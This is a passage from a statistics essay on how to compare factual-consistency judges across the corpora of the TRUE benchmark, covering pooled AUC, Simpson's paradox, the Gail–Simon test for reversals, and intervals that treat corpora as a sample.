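Here g1 is the share of all good texts that come from corpus 1, b1 is the share of all bad texts that come from corpus 1, and g2 and b2 are the same shares for corpus 2. AUC12 is the probability that a good text from corpus 1 outscores a bad text from corpus 2. The first two terms contain the per-corpus AUCs, and the last two contain the comparisons across corpora. If we merged the nine corpora in *TRUE*'s average, 74% of the pairs would compare texts from different corpora.

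A very good judge can lose because of these cross-corpus pairs. Take two corpora of equal size, each with half good and half bad texts, and a judge A that gives these scores:

| | Good texts | Bad texts |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Corpus 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Judge A has an AUC of 1 on each corpus, but it scores every text in corpus 1 higher than every text in corpus 2. The good texts in corpus 2 therefore rank below the bad texts in corpus 1. These misranked pairs make up a quarter of all pairs of a good and a bad text, so A's pooled AUC is 0.75.

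Judge B has an AUC of only 0.8 on each corpus, but its scores have the same distribution in both, so its AUC across corpora and its pooled AUC are also 0.8. Judge A has the higher macro-average (1 versus 0.8), but B has the higher pooled AUC (0.8 versus 0.75).

Pooling can lower a judge's AUC further as the number of corpora grows. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows that a judge that is perfect within each corpus can have a pooled AUC as low as ½ + 1/(2K) on K equal, balanced corpora. With nine corpora, this is 0.556, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

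Pooling can also make a useless judge look accurate. Judge C ignores the content of the texts and gives 1 to everything from corpus 1 and 0 to everything from corpus 2. Its AUC is 0.5 on each corpus, because all the scores are tied. Suppose 90% of corpus 1 is good and only 10% of corpus 2 is. If the corpora are the same size, 81% of the pairs consist of a good text from corpus 1 and a bad one from corpus 2, and C gets all of these right. Another 18% are ties within a corpus, and C gets the remaining 1% wrong. Its pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.18/2, or 0.90.

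The corpora in *TRUE* also differ widely in their label balance. A judge that recognized which corpus a text came from, and used that corpus's share of consistent texts as the score, would have a pooled AUC of 0.65 on the nine corpora without checking any facts. An LLM judge could do this to some extent, since news summaries and chat replies look very different. This would help little on other corpora, because the shares mostly reflect how each team built its corpus.

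*TRUE* does pool the corpora in one analysis, which examines how source length affects its three best judges. It merges every corpus except VitaminC, whose size might have distorted the results, and computes one AUC for each of six length ranges. All three judges do worse on sources longer than about 200 words. But the longest sources are probably mostly news articles from the summarization corpora, so the ranges differ in task as well as length, and the pooled AUCs don't show which difference explains the drop.

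### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a comparison changes direction when we merge groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) explains it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. However, women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. If we average men's and women's acceptance rates separately across departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, the rate for women is higher.

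Judges A and B are an artificial example of the paradox for AUC, but it also occurs in real data. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a model to detect breast cancer in American and British mammograms. In their test set, 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones showed cancer. They then retrained the model on equal samples from the two countries, so that recognizing where an image came from would help it less.

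| Model | AUC, US exams | AUC, UK exams | AUC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Retrained | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |

The retrained model is better in both countries but has a lower pooled AUC, so anyone who looked only at the pooled figure would have kept the worse model. The pooled AUC is lower because of pairs that combine a British cancer with an American exam without cancer, which make up 77% of the pairs in the merged test set. The published AUCs imply that the original model ranked about 98% of these pairs correctly and the retrained one about 93%.

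Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for the same effect in 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave to four sets of questions. They compared 35 methods of scoring how uncertain the model was about each answer, and used AUC to measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. In 239 pairs of methods, one method had the higher AUC on all four sets in a held-out half of the data. In 66 of these pairs, the other method had the higher pooled AUC for at least one mix of the sets.

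The 66 reversals are a worst case because the team deliberately searched for the mixes that produced them. Many also depend on what counts as a right answer. Of 62 such reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three definitions of a right answer that the team tried. A similar test used distorted photographs in four groups. In 15 of its 18 comparisons, the same method won in every group, and no mix of the groups reversed any of these 15 results on held-out photographs.

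<br>

One remedy is to replace each score with its rank within its own corpus before pooling. This removed all 66 reversals. It would also put judge A ahead of judge B again and leave judge C with an AUC of 0.5. But when the corpora have different shares of good texts, ranking removes information about the difference in quality between them. In the example where 90% of one corpus and 10% of the other are good, even a perfect judge would have a pooled AUC of only 0.68 with ranks.

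### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine patients from several hospitals. They call a variable such as hospital or age a covariate, and here the covariate is the corpus. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) compares each patient who has the disease only with healthy people who have the same covariate value. Its example is PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels and are also more likely to have cancer, so part of the test's apparent accuracy in a pooled ROC curve comes from age.

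Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a test that is equally accurate at two centres but gives higher readings at one. When 36% of the people at one centre and 83% at the other had the disease, the pooled ROC curve was too high, as with judge C. When 50% had the disease at both centres, the pooled curve was too low, as with judge A.

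With separate corpora, the area under the adjusted curve is another weighted average of the per-corpus AUCs. Each corpus is weighted by its number of "cases", which in medicine are the people with the disease. Q2 leads ANLI by 3.9 points on the nine corpora if we treat the consistent texts as cases, and by 2.7 if we treat the inconsistent ones as cases, which makes more sense for a judge that looks for errors. The two leads differ because the choice of cases changes the weights, though it doesn't change an ordinary AUC.

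The word "pooled" can cause confusion here. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) reports "pooled" AUCs that are averages of separate AUCs for each group of patients. The researchers averaged the AUCs because merging the patients could reward a model for telling the groups apart.

A true pooled AUC is still the right measure for some purposes. Suppose a developer filters summaries and chatbot answers through one judge with one threshold. Judge A's higher scores on one corpus are then a real defect, because no single threshold accepts all the good texts and rejects all the bad ones. If the developer can set a separate threshold for each task, A is perfect. Movahhedrad and colleagues likewise recommend the macro-average when people use the ranking only within each task, and the pooled AUC when one score has to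 rank texts across tasks. In the second case, the merged corpora also need the same mix of tasks, and the same share of good texts within each task, as the developer's own data.

### Mean rank and win rate

Some benchmarks average ranks instead of scores. The best judge on a corpus gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the mean rank is the average over corpora. A judge's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other judges that it wins, over all corpora, with ties counting one half. For M judges,

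win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so the two measures always put the judges in the same order, as *fev-bench* (2025) shows. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by position, also gives this order if there are no ties. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark of models that represent texts as numbers, reports Borda ranks alongside the plain average and an average weighted by task category.

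If we rank the nine judges in *TRUE*'s main table on each of the nine corpora, ANLI has a mean rank of 2.44, SummaC 2.61 and Q2 2.67. Their win rates are 82%, 80% and 79%. These figures count every corpus equally. If we count the three task families equally instead, Q2 moves ahead of ANLI, with a mean rank of 2.3 against 2.8, so we still have to choose weights when we use ranks.

Ranking also discards the size of each difference. ANLI beats Q2 by 1.6 points on FRANK and by 9.2 on MNBM, but ANLI ranks first and Q2 third on both corpora. A judge that is slightly better on most corpora and much worse on the rest can therefore have the best mean rank.

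Another problem with mean rank is that the order of two judges can depend on a third judge's scores. If SummaC had scored 0.4 points higher on FRANK and 0.7 points higher on BEGIN, it would have overtaken ANLI on both corpora. Q2's rank would have stayed the same because it is below both judges there. ANLI and Q2 would then have tied on mean rank, even though neither judge's AUC had changed.

Ranks are most useful when the scores have different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores some image tasks by overlap, where higher is better, and others by error, where lower is better, so an average of the raw scores would mean nothing. AUCs already share a scale, so they don't need ranks for this reason, although a one-point difference may still matter more on one corpus than on another.

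Ranks also limit how much a judge can gain from one corpus, because it can place no higher than first. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train on to reach the top of a leaderboard with 4,507 models. The median model would have to be trained on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the plain average and 22 if it used the win rate.

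Another option is to fit a single scale to all the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the score as σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

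The method requires a strong assumption. If the slopes are positive, the model with the higher C should do better on every benchmark, so any change in the order is treated as an error in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and they found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Applied to *TRUE*, a single scale would place either ANLI or Q2 higher on every corpus. It would then treat either Q2's 8-point leads on two dialogue corpora or ANLI's 9-point and 13-point leads on two summarization corpora as errors.

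## When the better judge changes from task to task

ANLI beats FactCC, an older judge trained on artificially corrupted summaries, on all eleven corpora in *TRUE*. Its lead ranges from 4.6 points on SummEval to 32 on VitaminC, so the average is a poor guide to the size of the lead on any particular corpus.

ANLI scores higher than Q2 on some corpora and lower on others. Its average lead of 0.8 points combines leads of 9.2 on MNBM and 12.9 on QAGS-XSum with deficits of more than 8 on two dialogue corpora. Someone who picks ANLI for its higher average and then uses it on dialogue like DialFact's gets an AUC 8.4 points lower than Q2's.

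Medical researchers distinguish the same two situations. They call it a quantitative, or non-crossover, interaction when a drug helps some patients more than others, and a qualitative, or crossover, interaction when it helps some patients and harms others. In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for the qualitative kind, which they considered more important in practice because it often affects which treatment a patient should get. We call a crossover between judges a reversal.

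### The Gail–Simon test

A change of sign proves little by itself. If ANLI's true lead were 0.8 points everywhere, Q2 would still come out ahead on a corpus as small as QAGS-CNNDM almost 40% of the time. The null hypothesis of the test is that one judge is at least as good as the other on every corpus. For k independent corpora, the test works like this:

1. On each corpus, divide the difference in AUC by its standard error and square the result.
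2. Add up the squares for the corpora where judge A is ahead, and separately for those where judge B is ahead.
3. Call the smaller sum G. It is large only if there is strong evidence in both directions.

The p-value is

p = Σ (from h = 1 to k − 1) Binomial(h; k − 1, ½) × P(χ²ₕ > G)

The formula comes from the case where a false alarm is most likely. Suppose A is far better on one corpus and exactly equal to B on the others. B then scores higher on each of the others half the time, so the number of corpora where it scores higher, h, behaves like the number of heads in k − 1 coin tosses. B's sum adds up h squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom.

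With two corpora, the test requires each judge to win one of them by at least 1.645 standard errors, and with more corpora it is stricter. *R/gailSimon.R* (Held, 2024), a short program for the test, includes an example with four groups. The differences are 0.163, −0.114, −0.047 and −0.151, with standard errors of 0.079, 0.069, 0.061 and 0.055. The positive difference is 2.07 standard errors from zero, which would be significant on its own. G is 4.28, but p is 0.088 because one group in four can easily stand out by chance.

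SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes a one-sided version of the test, which suits a claim that judge A is never worse than judge B. Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, propose a range test, which uses the most extreme result in each direction and has more power in some situations.

*TRUE* doesn't publish standard errors, so those in the table below are estimates from Hanley and McNeil's formula, again assuming independent examples and a correlation of 0.5.

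| Corpus | ANLI minus Q2, points | Standard error | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| SummEval | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| MNBM | 9.2 | 1.8 | 25.0 |
| QAGS-CNNDM | −1.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| QAGS-XSum | 12.9 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| BEGIN | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Q2 corpus | −8.2 | 1.4 | 34.1 |
| DialFact | −8.4 | 0.5 | 289.4 |
| PAWS | −3.3 | 0.4 | 65.7 |

The squares add up to 48.8 for ANLI and 389.5 for Q2, so G is 48.8. With nine corpora, a G above 10.2 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value for 48.8 is about 3 in a billion. The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. G would still be about 25 if the correlation were 0, and about 27 if all the summaries of an article counted as one example (MNBM has five per article and SummEval has 16).

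### Noise and hindsight

Some of the reversals may well be noise, and a skeptic could also object that someone picked them out after seeing the results. Q2 leads on one of the five summarization corpora, QAGS-CNNDM, but the Gail–Simon test on those five gives p = 0.78, so there is no good evidence that Q2 is better on any of them. Among the three dialogue corpora, ANLI's lead on BEGIN gives p = 0.10, so that reversal is uncertain.

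If we group corpora by which judge won, the groups will always show a reversal. *TRUE* avoids this by grouping its corpora by task. As the previous section showed, ANLI leads by 4.8 points on summarization, while Q2 leads by 4.6 on dialogue and 3.3 on paraphrases. The standard errors of these differences are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. For the three groups, G is 24.0, well above the critical value of 4.2, and p is about 2 in a million.

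New data are an even better check. Five of the corpora have separate test sets, and *TRUE* reports the AUCs on those too:

| Corpus | ANLI minus Q2, development data | ANLI minus Q2, test data |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| BEGIN | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| DialFact | −8.4 | −9.1 |
| PAWS | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| VitaminC | 6.9 | 6.2 |

All five differences keep their sign and none changes by more than 2 points, but the order of the averages changes. On the test data, again without VitaminC, Q2 averages 85.2 and ANLI 83.8. The test average leaves out the four summarization corpora that have no test set in *TRUE*, including the two on which ANLI has its largest leads. Q2 also leads on the development data of the four corpora in the test average, so sampling error isn't the reason for the change.

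### A reversal caused by labels

On the SummaC benchmark, the better of the two SummaC judges averages 74.4 in balanced accuracy, compared with 69.4 for QuestEval, a judge that uses questions and answers. But on Polytope, a corpus of news summaries, QuestEval scores 70.3 and the SummaC judge scores 62.7. Laban and colleagues report that QuestEval's lead on Polytope is significant at the 5% level, although only about 42 of the 634 test summaries are labelled consistent.

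This reversal seems to come from the labels. Polytope's annotators marked several types of error, including "omission", where a summary leaves out a key point, and "addition", where it includes unnecessary material. Laban and colleagues counted both as factual inconsistencies. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) relabelled these summaries because, they note, most are copied from the article and factually consistent. With the new labels, SummaC scored 76.0 and QuestEval 73.1.

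QuestEval's design probably explains its earlier lead. It also writes questions about the source and tries to answer them from the summary, so it scores summaries lower when they leave things out. This helps if the labels treat omissions as errors. We can't attribute the whole change to the labels, because Fabbri and colleagues ran the judges again and some other results moved too. The gap between SummaC and QuestEval changed by 10.5 points on Polytope, but by at most 5.3 points on any other corpus.

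Fabbri and colleagues also built their own judge, QAFactEval, which beats QuestEval on all six corpora by 1.2 to 17.6 points. Their best version adds an entailment model and has the highest average of the 14 judges they compared, at 79.5. They mark its improvement over earlier judges as significant only on FRANK and for the average, which doesn't establish that it is better on every corpus. On XSumFaith, which uses the same summaries as MNBM, this version scores 60.9, while BertScore-FFCI, which has the second-lowest average of the 14, scores 68.8.

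### Why the order changes

The simplest judge in *TRUE*'s main table, F1, measures how many words a text shares with its source. Its AUC averages only 63.8, but on BEGIN it reaches 86.4, 3.8 points above ANLI. Counting words works well there because consistent responses have an average overlap of 0.55 with their source, and inconsistent ones only 0.21. In PAWS, many false paraphrases were made by swapping words, so both classes have an overlap of about 0.94, and F1's AUC is 51.1, close to guessing.

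**Source length.** Length can't be the main explanation for where ANLI leads. ANLI leads on four of the five summarization corpora, where the median source has between 287 and 550 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with about 22 in the dialogue corpora. But it also leads on BEGIN, FEVER and VitaminC, where the sources are short too.

**Personal statements.** A chatbot may say that it has never heard of stamps and then correctly define "philately". The *TRUE* team excludes personal statements from its definition of factual consistency, but an entailment model treats them as unsupported claims. The team found errors caused by personal statements in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses it analysed by hand. This may partly explain why Q2 does better on dialogue. It can't fully explain Q2's 8.4-point lead on DialFact, where the team used only responses that make factual claims.

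Differences in labelling may explain why ANLI does better on BEGIN and Q2 does better on the Q2 corpus, even though both corpora contain responses from systems trained on the same dialogue collection, Wizard of Wikipedia. BEGIN's annotators labelled each sentence by whether the source entails it, which is what ANLI estimates. Three of the Q2 paper's authors labelled the Q2 corpus, so the labels may reflect the same notion of consistency that the Q2 judge measures. These explanations are plausible but untested, though they suggest that "dialogue" is too broad a category to predict which judge will be better.

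**Training data.** FactCC was trained on synthetic errors designed for the FactCC corpus. In Laban and colleagues' results, its balanced accuracy is 75.9 on that corpus but 59.4 on FRANK, where it scores lowest of the eight judges. BARTScore shows a similar pattern. Fabbri and colleagues compared a version trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries, with an entailment judge trained on the Adversarial NLI data. The table gives the correlation of each judge's scores with human ratings.

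| Summaries | BARTScore | Entailment judge |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| FRANK, XSum part | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| QAGS, XSum part | 0.17 | 0.39 |

BARTScore is ahead on both sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries and behind on both sets from XSum, another news collection, though the gap on FRANK's XSum part is tiny. Training data may not be the only cause, because XSum's summaries also paraphrase more.

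When two judges have different weaknesses, combining them often works better than choosing between them. The *TRUE* team averaged the scores that ANLI and Q2 gave each text, and the averaged score had a higher AUC than either judge on nine of the eleven corpora. Its mean AUC over the usual nine corpora is 84.7. Using ANLI for summarization and Q2 for dialogue and paraphrases would give only 83.3, even though we chose that rule after seeing the results.

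### Reversals between LLM judges

Godbole and Jia tested newer judges on 14 corpora of claims and source documents. GPT-4-turbo had an average balanced accuracy of 76.9, and the specialist Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 76.7. GPT-4-turbo was ahead on eight corpora, Bespoke on five, and they tied on one. GPT-4-turbo's largest lead was 4.4 points on summaries of recent news, and Bespoke's was 5.5 points on Wice, a corpus of claims from Wikipedia. The order also differed between two corpora from the same project, TofuEval. Bespoke led by 3.6 points on summaries from MediaSum, and GPT-4-turbo led by 4.1 points on summaries from MeetingBank.

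We don't have standard errors for these differences. If the standard errors were all equal, the Gail–Simon test would detect a reversal at the 5% level only if they were about 2.1 points or less. In a corpus with 100 unsupported claims, a judge that catches 70% of them has a standard error of 2.3 points in balanced accuracy from those claims alone. Some of the apparent reversals could therefore be noise.

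The two judges clearly make different mistakes. Godbole and Jia found that, on five of the 14 corpora, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one judge were rejected by both. A developer who uses a judge to find and study a system's errors would often look at quite different examples depending on which judge they used.

Word overlap affects these judges too. Godbole and Jia sorted the claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appear in the source. All five judges they studied tended to accept unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. On summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. Which judge performs better on a corpus may therefore depend partly on how much the systems in it copy from their sources.

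Godbole and Jia ran a controlled experiment on document length. They ran Bespoke on whole documents, all of which fit within its input limit, and also on 500-token chunks, as judges with a shorter limit require. A claim counts as supported if at least one chunk supports it, so a claim that combines facts from distant parts of a document may be marked unsupported.

| Corpus | Bespoke, whole documents | Bespoke, chunks | GPT-4-turbo |
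|---|---|---|---|
| Wice | 85.3 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 62.3 | 64.5 | 63.3 |
| Average of 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

Chunking lowers Bespoke's average by only 0.8 points, but it changes which judge is ahead on both Wice and AggreFact-CNN. On Wice, the share of supported claims that Bespoke wrongly rejects rises from 15.7% to 35.7%. The differences on AggreFact-CNN are small enough to be due to chance.

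Scoring rules can have a similar effect. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on cybersecurity benchmarks. The models answered questions rather than judging texts, but the comparison has the same structure. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, contain two pairs of very similar tasks. The model rankings within these pairs had Kendall correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models switched order between the two tasks. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to differences in scoring, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit and whether a different name for the same hacker group counts as correct.

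### Three quick checks on an average

The Gail–Simon test needs a standard error for each corpus, and many papers publish only a table of scores. Oh (2026), in *Position*, suggests three checks that need nothing else:

- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. A lead fails if this is 0.2 or less.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader is ahead. A lead fails at 60% or less.
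- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the leader its lead. To find it, we remove the leader's best tasks first. A lead fails at 20% or less.

Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards, comparing every pair of models among the top 20 (14 for the two forecasting leaderboards). The table shows the percentage of pairs that failed.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
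|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, two classes (tabular data) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
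| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

About 52% of the 1,702 comparisons failed at least one check. The two forecasting rows use the same models and data, so the difference between them comes from the error measure. Squaring the errors lets a few unusual datasets dominate the average.

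Failures were most common near the top of the ranking. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models failed, compared with 20% among the top 60. This is partly because the best models have similar scores, and a very small lead will usually fail. Failures were also more common with more tasks, rising from 30% of pairs with a sample of seven MMLU subjects to 39% with all 57.

We can apply the same checks to three comparisons from this section, using the original Polytope labels for SummaC:

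| Comparison | Effect size | Win rate | Removals that end the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI over Q2 | 0.11 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| GPT-4-turbo over Bespoke | 0.07 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| SummaC over QuestEval | 0.49 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

ANLI's lead over Q2 fails all three checks. It fails the third because it depends on QAGS-XSum. If we include FEVER and VitaminC, the effect size rises to 0.25 and the win rate to 64%, so the lead passes the first two checks. It still fails the third, because removing two of the eleven corpora eliminates it.

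SummaC passes every check, although it lost to QuestEval by a significant 7.6 points on Polytope. The checks measure how robust an average lead is, and a judge with a robust lead can still be the worse choice for one task. They also ignore sampling error, so they can't show why a lead fails. Oh acknowledges that a low win rate can mean either that different models do better on different tasks or that the evidence is weak. For ANLI and Q2, the Gail–Simon test and the repeated results on test data suggest that the better judge really does change between tasks. For GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke, we would need standard errors to tell.

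## Whether the result carries over to new tasks

ANLI leads Q2 by an average of 0.8 points on the nine corpora, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.0. This interval describes how much the average would change if annotators labelled new texts for the same nine corpora. But most people who pick a judge from a benchmark will use it on other kinds of text, so they need to know how the two judges would compare on corpora that aren't in *TRUE*.

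The interval from −0.4 to 2.0 was computed with the nine corpora held fixed, since only the texts vary between replicates. If we instead treat the nine as a sample of the corpora that researchers could have used, the interval also has to account for variation in the choice of corpora. A different nine might not include QAGS-XSum, where ANLI wins by 12.9 points.

Current benchmarks involve the same choice. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) discusses one example, programming tasks from several code repositories. Redrawing tasks within each repository is suitable if the benchmark's mix of repositories would stay the same, while redrawing whole repositories accounts for features shared by all tasks in a repository.

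### The variance of an average over corpora

A corpus's true difference is the one we would measure with unlimited texts of that kind. Write τ² for the variance of the true differences between corpora, σi² for the sampling variance on corpus i (the square of its standard error), and k for the number of corpora. Then

Var(mean difference) = τ²/k + (1/k²) × (σ1² + σ2² + … + σk²)

The first term comes from the limited number of corpora, and only more corpora can reduce it. With a million texts in each corpus, we would know ANLI's lead on all nine almost exactly, but we would still have only nine leads to average, and another nine corpora would have a different average. This term drops out if we treat the corpora as fixed. The second term comes from the limited number of texts and shrinks as annotators label more of them.

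For ANLI and Q2, the nine observed leads have a standard deviation of 7.2 points, or a variance of 51.3. Subtracting the average σi² of 3.2, which is the noise in the individual leads, leaves about 48 for τ². The true lead therefore has a standard deviation of about 7 points across corpora. This calculation is illustrative because the σi² come from the approximate standard errors in the previous section.

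The first term is 48/9, or 5.3, and the second is 29/81, or 0.4. The choice of corpora therefore accounts for 94% of the variance. The standard error is √5.7, or 2.4 points, which also equals 7.2/√9. With only nine observations, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.31 from the t distribution instead of 1.96, and it runs from −4.7 to 6.3.

Unlimited labels for the same nine corpora would narrow this interval only from ±5.5 points to ±5.3. Spreading the existing number of labels over 18 similar corpora, each half the size, would narrow it to ±3.7. But if ANLI's lead stayed at 0.8 points and the spread at 7.2, the interval would exclude zero only with more than 300 corpora.

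Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on a smaller scale. A small language model attempted 100 school maths problems built from templates. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

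τ² describes how the difference between two judges varies, which isn't the same as how difficult the corpora are. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested how well LLMs select relevant papers for literature reviews. Performance varied more between reviews than between LLMs. If a review is equally hard for two models, though, the difficulty cancels in their difference and adds nothing to τ². For ANLI and Q2 this helps only a little, because their AUCs have a correlation of just 0.35 across the nine corpora.

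### Predicting the difference on one new corpus

The interval from −4.7 to 6.3 covers the average over many similar corpora. Someone with one new task needs a prediction for a single corpus, and averaging can't reduce how far that corpus differs from the mean.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine trials of a treatment. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows how misleading the average alone can be by comparing eight real trials, whose results are consistent, with 80 invented trials whose results vary widely. Both sets have the same average effect. They also have the same standard error, because the larger number of invented trials makes up for their disagreement. A doctor could expect another trial to show a similar effect in the first case, but not in the second.

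Higgins and colleagues therefore recommend a prediction interval for the true effect in a new study. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives it as

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. This choice of t is an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ². The formula also assumes that the true effects have a normal distribution.

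For ANLI and Q2, t is 2.36 and the square root is 7.3, so the prediction is 0.8 ± 17.3 points. The table also compares ANLI with FactCC, the older judge that ANLI beats on every corpus.

| 95% interval for | ANLI minus Q2, points | ANLI minus FactCC, points |
|---|---|---|
| The average on these nine corpora | −0.4 to 2.0 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| The average over many similar corpora | −4.7 to 6.3 | 9.4 to 20.1 |
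| The true difference on one new corpus | −16.6 to 18.1 | −1.8 to 31.3 |

ANLI's lead varies about equally across corpora in the two comparisons, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 6.9 points. But its average lead over FactCC is 14.7 points, so it would very probably be ahead on a similar new corpus, although we can't predict by how much. Under the same model, ANLI has only a 54% chance of being ahead of Q2.

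Nine corpora also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the leads are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 4.8 to 13.7 points. A range of ±17.3 points would contain only about 80% of new differences if the standard deviation were 13.7, but nearly all if it were 4.8. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends interpreting prediction intervals cautiously even when their coverage is about right on average.

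### A bootstrap that redraws corpora

The bootstrap can also treat corpora as a sample. It then works like the hierarchical bootstrap for articles, one level up. For each replicate, we draw nine corpora with replacement from the original nine, then resample the texts within each drawn corpus (or whole articles, if several texts share one). If a corpus is drawn more than once, we resample its texts separately each time.

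If a claim extends beyond the tested tasks, a bootstrap that skips the upper levels can produce intervals that usually miss the true value. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of AI agents that operate apps, with repeated attempts at each task configuration. When the bootstrap redrew only the attempts, its intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Redrawing the configurations as well raised this to 56%.

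But with about ten corpora, even the full version is unreliable. Each replicate contains only about six different corpora on average, and 35% of replicates leave out QAGS-XSum. The percentile interval is also too narrow, as it is for small samples of texts. With n corpora, the bootstrap variance is (n − 1)/n times what it should be, and the interval extends only about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, where nine corpora require 2.31. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) points out the same variance problem for repeated training runs. Redrawing the texts as well offsets a small part of the shortfall.

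For ANLI and Q2, the interval would be about ±4.6 points instead of ±5.5. Such an interval would contain the true average about 91% of the time if the corpora were a random sample from a normal distribution. Qiu's result for ten templates is somewhat worse. When the bootstrap redrew whole templates, its intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, compared with 93% with 20 and 97% with 50. The ten templates came from three difficulty levels, so each level had only three or four to redraw. In a similar test with programming tasks, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one.

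Qiu estimates the variation between sources from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to at least 93% for the model's average score on a single attempt. A benchmark with three corpora could likewise take its estimate of τ² from an earlier comparison, provided that comparison involved similar judges and tasks.

Another option is to draw new true values from a fitted distribution instead of reusing the observed corpora. Noma, Matsushima and Ishii (2020), in *Confidence interval for the AUC of SROC curve and some related methods*, do this in a meta-analysis of 44 studies of three imaging methods for detecting cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. For each replicate, they draw a true accuracy for every study from a normal distribution, then draw the study's data. The replicates can include studies unlike any of the 44. But with nine corpora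 the fitted distribution would depend on the same poor estimate of τ², so this method can't make up for the shortage of corpora either.

### Tests that count each corpus once

A simpler approach is to treat each corpus as one observation. Demšar (2006) argues for this in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* and stresses that the sample size is then the number of data sets, not the number of examples in them.

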